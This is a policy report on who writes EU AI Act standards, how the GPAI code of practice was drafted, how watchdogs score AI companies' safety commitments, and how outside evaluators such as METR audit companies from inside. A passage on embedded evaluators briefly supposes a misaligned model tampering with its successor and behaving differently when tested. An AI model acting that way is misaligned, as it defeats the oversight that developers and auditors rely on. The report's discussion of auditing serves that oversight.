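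Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the first standard for the Act, on quality management, reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, more than three years after the original request. A draft standard on testing AI systems for bias opened for public comment the same month.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Their code of conduct also tells participants not to reveal who else was in the room when they use information from a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, therefore relied on what members disclosed themselves. The group searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles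 and similar pages. It identified 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55% of the committee. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, most of which had only one member. Microsoft and IBM each had four members.

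The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the sample left out 57 of them. The share working for companies or consultancies would then be 39% if none of those 57 did and 68% if all of them did. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but the sample alone isn't enough to establish that companies and consultancies had a majority. The sample may also be biased, since a consultant who sells advice on standards has more reason to list their membership online than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect such a bias.

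In January 2025 the Commission accepted that industry was the majority and called this a "functional feature" of technical standards. But thirteen months later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission gave no response rate, and the share may have been inflated if civil society experts were more likely to reply.

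The two counts may also disagree less than they seem to, because the questionnaire may have treated consultants as independent, while the campaigners grouped them with companies. If consultants are counted as independent and none of the 29 "others" worked for industry, the campaigners' data put 89 of the 143 people (62%) outside industry. Counting the 24 consultants as industry lowers that to 65 people (45%). The campaigners did so because their sources believed that large technology firms pay some consultants to speak on national committees. Consultants don't have to name their clients, so outsiders can't tell which grouping is more accurate.

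### Seats and influence

In a count of members, someone who skims the emails counts as much as someone who writes the text. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote standards. If three of those five worked for the same company, that would matter more than whether industry held 45% or 55% of the seats.

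Working groups decide by consensus, which gives an advantage to companies that can send several people. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch, and then send experts to JTC 21 from each. One experienced participant recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to voice similar opinions, and said they later realised that all of them had the same line manager. Speakers in meetings give only their name and country. According to the European Commission, the full membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert, so it would not reveal shared employers either.

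These accounts come from a campaign group's interviews, and several interviewees were anonymous. More than one described the same practice, which makes their accounts of it more credible, but they did not show how often the practice changed a standard.

Companies are also well represented in the national committees that decide how each country votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed at home, even if their employer would prefer another, but a leader with time to spare can do a lot to shape that position.

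EU law gives four organisations the right to take part, without a vote, on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The EU pays each of them an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months to get access to documents. The small-business organisation nevertheless runs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents workers, leads the task group on inclusiveness.

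A dispute over quality management is better evidence of influence than any of the counts. According to an expert who sat on both the European and international committees, large US technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing JTC 21's work on the subject. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

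The companies outnumbered the other participants and had experience and an existing text, but they failed to get that text adopted unchanged. They faced a law with a different purpose and a regulator that could reject the result. Companies that write best practices for themselves face neither. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that companies welcomed the delay, but nobody produced evidence that it was deliberate.

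### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 the campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman opened case 1974/2025/MIK, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, on 26 September 2025 with 13 questions for the Commission and a list of documents to inspect.

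The legal dispute was about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing some of them. The campaigners argued that the same openness should apply while experts are still writing the standards. The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. On the Commission's view, the public has no right to read a standard while it can still influence the text, except during the public enquiry near the end of drafting.

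The campaigners had also suggested applying the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude AI companies and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but not a reason to let them take part without disclosing their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

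In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* listed public access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition as unresolved. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from standards bodies.

The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records a finding of no maladministration on 25 November 2026. Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies to be more transparent and suggested several ways to do so. Her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to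 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), emphasizes the suggestions more than the finding.

The Ombudsman's decision clears the Commission but does not establish who dominates JTC 21. She oversees EU institutions, not private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, and her suggestions are not binding.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standards (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposals would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). More seats for small firms would change the balance within industry, but would not by themselves make public who employs the experts.

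### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The AI Act provides for a code of practice for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, which the harmonised standards for high-risk systems don't cover. Companies may sign the code to show how they meet their legal duties. One participant in the standards work described the code to Corporate Europe Observatory as "standards-light".

JTC 21's experts write their own drafts, but independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the code. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The Commission received 430 submissions before drafting began, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. The chairs ran four working groups, published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments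 on each. The final code appeared in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

Model providers also attended workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without the other participants. There was a practical reason for this, since providers know what their tests can detect and how long the tests take. But campaign groups could not hear companies' accounts of what was feasible or challenge them at these workshops.

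In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in a report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, that this access had helped companies to weaken the code. The treatment of discrimination is a useful test of that claim. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the "systemic" risks that every signatory had to assess, alongside such dangers as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. The final code has four compulsory risks:

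- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

The code also requires companies to follow a set process for identifying other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination therefore lost its guaranteed coverage in the code and later regained only weaker coverage.

This sequence is consistent with the campaigners' claim but doesn't prove it. Companies may have persuaded the chairs in a private workshop, or the chairs may have concluded on their own that discrimination depends more on how people use a model than on how powerful it is. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need workshop records and each company's written comments to compare with the changes between drafts.

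Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

Companies that refuse to sign the EU code of practice, as Meta did, must still meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models and show the Commission in some other way that they do. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Seoul commitments and the White House accord, by contrast, placed no obligations on companies that refused them.

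Signing the code helps a company demonstrate compliance, but it does not give the company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory has broken the law.

The code's eighth safety commitment, which illustrates what the legal backing adds, covers who inside a company is responsible for severe risks, much like the four layers of control in the White House accord. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its three parts. A company must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must give the people assigned these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture".

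The company has to describe the division of responsibilities in its safety framework and give that framework to the Commission's AI Office. Officials there can see whether anyone holds each responsibility, ask what resources those people have, and start a process that may end in a fine. Under the White House accord, no regulator has a comparable right to see how responsibilities are divided. But the EU public may learn little more than the American public, because companies can publish a summary of the framework that leaves out sensitive details.

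Wording such as "healthy risk culture" remains vague even with legal backing. In an analysis published more than a year after the code, the Commission identified the division of responsibilities as the part most in need of clarification and offered a detailed checklist for it. The checklist gives companies and officials a more definite basis for comparison, although companies didn't sign it.

### The Seoul Statement on AI standards

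International standards bodies have also begun to acknowledge the complaints about who takes part. In December 2025 ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, held a summit in Seoul for an invited audience of about 300. It was separate from the 2024 government summit that produced the Seoul commitments.

The three organisations issued a statement with four aims: to have standards take account of AI's effects on society as well as its technical performance, to better understand how standards affect human rights, to include a wider range of people in the work, and to help more countries develop the necessary expertise.

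The statement has no test of conformity, so, like the New Delhi commitments, it gives outsiders little to check.

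## Scores of company compliance from public documents

EU officials can ask a company for its internal safety documents, but researchers, journalists and campaign groups usually have only what the company publishes. Several of them have used these public documents to score companies on their promises. They break each promise into small questions, search the documents for answers and add up the points.

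### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments. Fifteen of the companies signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. The promise to red-team new models, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its own models, whether outside experts also test them, and whether the tests cover all the risks on the White House list.

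The researchers collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and product rules, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed. They accepted only what the company had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, so leaks and newspaper investigations did not affect its score.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They gave the same score in 363 cases, or 75.6%. That is about halfway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50% that two people would reach by tossing coins, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial agreement. The whole team discussed the other 117 cases and agreed on a score for each. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

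On average, the companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came top with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments differ widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users identify AI-generated audio and video | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
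| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team new models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% |

The paper's lowest average score, for weight security, is 17% in its summary but 23% in its results section. The gap comes from one of the 16 companies, Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but the table of scores gives all three points. If the text is right, the weight security average is 17% and the overall average falls from 53.3% to 52.7%. The abstract of the published conference version by Wang and colleagues gives an overall average of 54%.

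The highest figure is inflated. Companies that made no audio or video models received full marks for labelling AI-generated content, because they had nothing to label. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of this lead came from membership, which counted as evidence for two indicators on sharing information, but those indicators account for less than 7 percentage points of the gap. The rest could reflect better safety work, or the fact that large AI developers employ more people to write about it. The members were also among the first companies to sign, and the researchers suspect that the commitments were a better fit for early signatories' existing practices.

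### What a zero means

One of the three indicators on weight security is whether a company limits access to a model's weights to staff whose jobs require it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each received the point. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, described secure research environments with controls on who could enter them.

Anthropic received a zero because its safety policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company used them to restrict access to weights. Amazon received the same score because the scorers found no relevant evidence. Neither score measures how many employees could copy the weights, so Anthropic's restrictions may have been as tight as OpenAI's.

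OpenAI scored 25 points and Anthropic 24, so a clearer sentence in Anthropic's policy would have tied them for first place.

The companies never promised to publish most of this evidence, but Wang and colleagues consider it fair to score them on it because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies say they support transparency. They also note that at least one company satisfied each of the indicators on weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without helping anyone steal the weights.

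A point does not prove good conduct, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child-safety group, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet the researchers note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

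Some companies had published their own accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers disagreed with parts of them. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted this as public reporting. To get credit for sharing information, a company had to share something it had not already made public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it did not say the programme covered its AI systems.

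A company can also satisfy the wording of a commitment while doing little. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review of the first year, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For instance, Microsoft's programme of rewards for reporting flaws excluded jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft full marks for rewarding outside reports, because their two indicators covered whether a company offered such rewards and whether existing programmes included AI, not which flaws qualified.

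Stein-Perlman also said that Meta did not appear to test whether its models could copy themselves, a risk listed in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking skills, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication. Whether that is enough depends on how closely results on a hacking test match results on a self-replication test, which a yes-or-no score cannot reflect.

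### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to score, but two groups of graders still counted differently.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories in a tracker released in February 2025, just after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. The Midas Project judged the quality of companies' safety policies as well as whether they existed, and it criticised even OpenAI and Microsoft for vague risk thresholds.

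METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, counts documents without grading them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with a published framework, including Meta and xAI. Eight of the 20 eventual signatories had none:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the only three Chinese signatories
- Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute
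- IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance
- Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. A generous grader might accept their documents, but METR did not count them as frameworks for severe risks.

The Chinese companies without frameworks may still do safety work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers of many public AI services in China must pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies also made a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking abilities without publishing the results. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but graders would also miss unpublished tests by a company that did. However,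 the Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, so passing an official assessment is a poor substitute for a framework on catastrophic risks.

Homewood and colleagues found 12 companies with frameworks in May 2025, and METR also found 12 that December. There seems to have been no full recount since. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. So at most 18 of the 20 signatories could have kept the promise by then. The deadline had passed almost a year and a half earlier.

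### What the frameworks contain

In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation checked the 12 frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
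| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |

Thresholds were central to what companies promised in Seoul, but METR found none in a quarter of the published frameworks. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had set conditions for halting both development and deployment, and only these six had all nine elements. So fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published a framework that covered the strongest part of the Seoul text.

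METR's comparison establishes whether a framework addresses a subject, but not how thoroughly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, assessed thoroughness in the same 12 companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each one on 65 weighted criteria and gives Anthropic 34%, although its framework contained everything on METR's list.

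These comparisons also go out of date quickly. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and then revised it four times, reaching version 3.4. Graders have to reread the policy after each revision because a new version can remove promises as well as add them.

### The AI Safety Index

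The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers much more than any one pledge. Its fourth edition (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for extreme risks, governance, and information sharing.

The institute's staff compiled the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Like Wang and colleagues, they relied mainly on company documents, but also used news reports and safety benchmark results. They sent each company a 35-question survey, and five of the nine answered it. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the US scale, where A is worth 4, B 3, C 2 and D 1.

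| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | No |

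The nine scores average 1.27, roughly a D+. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four did worse in the later one, three did the same and only Meta did better.

Some of this apparent decline may come from changes in the grading. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use of AI, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition, so its fall from fourth place to seventh may partly reflect missing information. But the reviewers also found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

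The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it assumes official company reports are truthful because it can't verify them, and that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work. For this reason, it does not grade what companies spend on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. The institute's approach leaves out an important safeguard, while theirs penalises companies for secrecy that may be justified.

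In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the Index's method penalised companies that release their model weights for anyone to download, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said that open models allow independent scrutiny, and that a few companies should not decide in private what is safe for everyone.

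The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining a model, which is very hard once the weights are public. Open weights also let outsiders run their own tests without asking permission. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, or why its models did poorly on the safety benchmarks, which measure how models behave.

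The institute tried to limit another possible bias by giving the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they would not take the lack of a Western-style policy document as proof that a Chinese company had no safeguards. The reviewers still criticised Z.ai for deferring entirely to government guidance on extreme risks.

The panel's views matter more here than in a yes-or-no rubric, because each reviewer chooses the weights. Axios points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep all its promises and still get no credit on that indicator. Another indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey.

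The institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the seven reviewers agreed about a company or whether one harsh grade pulled down the average. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published all 480 scores with a reason for each, which lets readers find the discrepancy over Palantir.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford researchers publish a narrower index that grades only openness. It gives a score out of 100 to developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The questions range from where the training data came from to how people use the finished model.

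*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, after rising by 21 points between the first two editions. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest with 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happened after their models were released.

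The drop probably overstates how much companies cut back. The 2025 edition covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that this edition was the first to revise the original indicators. A company that published as much as before could have lost points on the new questions. The new entrants can't explain Meta's fall from 60 to 31, but the revised indicators may explain part of it. Someone would have to score Meta's 2024 documents against the 2025 questions to isolate the change in its behaviour.

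Companies can help prepare their own entries. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven of the 13 companies submitted a report on their main model: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic. Taking part lets companies correct omissions, but it may also raise their scores simply because their staff know where to find the answers.

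Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the four developers that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. On questions about how they built their models, they earned around five times as many points on average. Business customers may demand more documentation than the public does, in which case a high score reflects what buyers want as much as a commitment to safety.

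### Where the graders agree and disagree

Companies that appear in several of these exercises tend to keep roughly the same order, at least near the top and bottom:

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Elements METR found in its framework, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 9 of 9 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 9 of 9 | 2.66 |
| Google | 77% | 9 of 9 | 2.01 |
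| Microsoft | 73% | 9 of 9 | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 9 of 9 | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 67% | 8 of 9 | Not graded |
| IBM | 53% | No framework | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 6 of 9 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | 0.33 |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do well on all three measures, and Mistral does badly on the two that cover it. A reader can be fairly confident that those three companies publish more about safety than Mistral. The order among the high scorers is much less certain because it depends on small choices in the rubric. On the White House commitments, Google scores higher than Microsoft if each of the 30 indicators counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if each of the eight commitments counts equally.

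IBM is the clearest example of how the rubric determines a company's score. It leads the Transparency Index because it describes in detail how it builds its models, but it satisfied only about half of the White House indicators and has no framework that METR accepts. Someone who wants to know what is in a training dataset would rank IBM first, but Anthropic and Google disclose more about when they would stop developing a dangerous model.

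Graders can reach opposite conclusions about the same company. METR lists accountability as present in xAI's framework because xAI says there that it intends to provide some oversight. The Safety Index reviewers wrote that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. Both could be right, because METR looked for a stated intention and the reviewers looked for a working arrangement.

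Agreement between the graders is also weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently, because they borrow from one another. Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the Transparency Index, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both projects. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for safety frameworks in its Safety Index from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. The institute's own panel set the grades, but if SaferAI's list omits something important, the Safety Index may well omit it too.

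### Money and independence

AI companies don't choose the people who score them, unlike the factories in Gujarat, which chose and paid their auditors. The graders can also read a company's website without a contract. The Future of Life Institute says its Safety Index reviewers volunteered. Wang and colleagues report that a Stanford fellowship funded Bommasani, who was also involved in the EU code of practice, and that Klyman finished the work before taking a government job. The Midas Project, METR and SaferAI are non-profits.

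Graders can have a stake in the result even if they take no money from the companies. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, so it has some reason to want them to succeed. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and low grades support its case. These interests don't make the scores wrong, but a grade published with its evidence and reasons deserves more trust than a letter alone.

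Companies control most of the evidence used to score them. Suppose one company restricts access to its model weights to 20 people but doesn't disclose this, while another publishes a strict policy but lets 500 people copy its weights. A grader working from public documents would give the point to the second company. The first could overtake it by publishing a paragraph describing its restrictions, without changing its security.

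These scores are partly meant to encourage companies to disclose more. The Future of Life Institute wants to create reputational pressure, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. More disclosure gives auditors and journalists something to check later. But a rising score might mean only that a company has learned what graders look for.

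The Safety Index comes closest to measuring conduct, because it includes tests of the models and reports of real incidents. Reviewers gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblower policy but lowered its governance grade because it had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. They could do so only because the dispute had become public. They found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, and disagreed about whether that deserved credit. A company can have a clean record because it has few critics or because journalists seldom investigate it.

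## Checks by outsiders with access inside the companies

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave METR, the non-profit evaluator, a private version. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

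Someone scoring the public documents would have recorded "less than two" and had no reason to doubt it. The statement wasn't false, but only a reader of both versions could see how close the estimate was to the threshold.

### What access adds

Outsiders tested AI models long before any of them worked inside the companies. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. But many outside tests took place on a finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why that is too late. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and a misaligned one could do harm in that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the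 company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Access also lets an outsider check a summary against the data behind it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and cited a survey on how people inside the company used them. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May using non-public material. It found that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

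METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. With only the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A company can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument, and a yes-or-no rubric would have given Anthropic credit just for publishing an argument.

### The frontier auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for turning such reviews into a regular system. Auditors would verify what a developer says about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep access to non-public information. The second means auditors would judge whether those systems and practices are adequate, not only whether they are compliant.

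The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model, for example for cyberattacks
- a model doing something its developer did not intend
- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use, because a careful test of one model can mislead if people take it as a verdict on the organisation. Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when one of them no longer held, since a conclusion about a chatbot may stop being true within days if the company changes the software around it.

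Audits differ in how much they can establish, and the paper grades them with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | What the result can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier developers |
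| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | More confidence about the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks deeply enough to detect a dishonest company | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

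Audits at the bottom and top of the scale differ mostly in how they deal with lying by the company. Suppose a company ran a test twice, failed once and gave the auditor only the passing result. An AAL-1 audit could easily miss this, and AAL-2 and AAL-3 audits might still miss it. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule it out, and nobody yet has the technical means to do that.

Most outside assessments in early 2026 fell short of even the first level, because they used only public information and products. When companies allowed more access, they usually did so through one-off contracts with secret terms, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

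The paper has authors from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which now assess AI companies from the inside. These three know the work well and would get more of it if companies adopted the plan. The first page includes a disclaimer, as the 2020 report did, that being an author does not mean endorsing every claim.

### METR at Anthropic

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment covering one month with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

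Anthropic went further when it started giving a METR team "employee-like" access, which it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

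METR's first large result appeared three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and drew on some fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

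METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One input was a benchmark index on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

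Readers can't narrow that range themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

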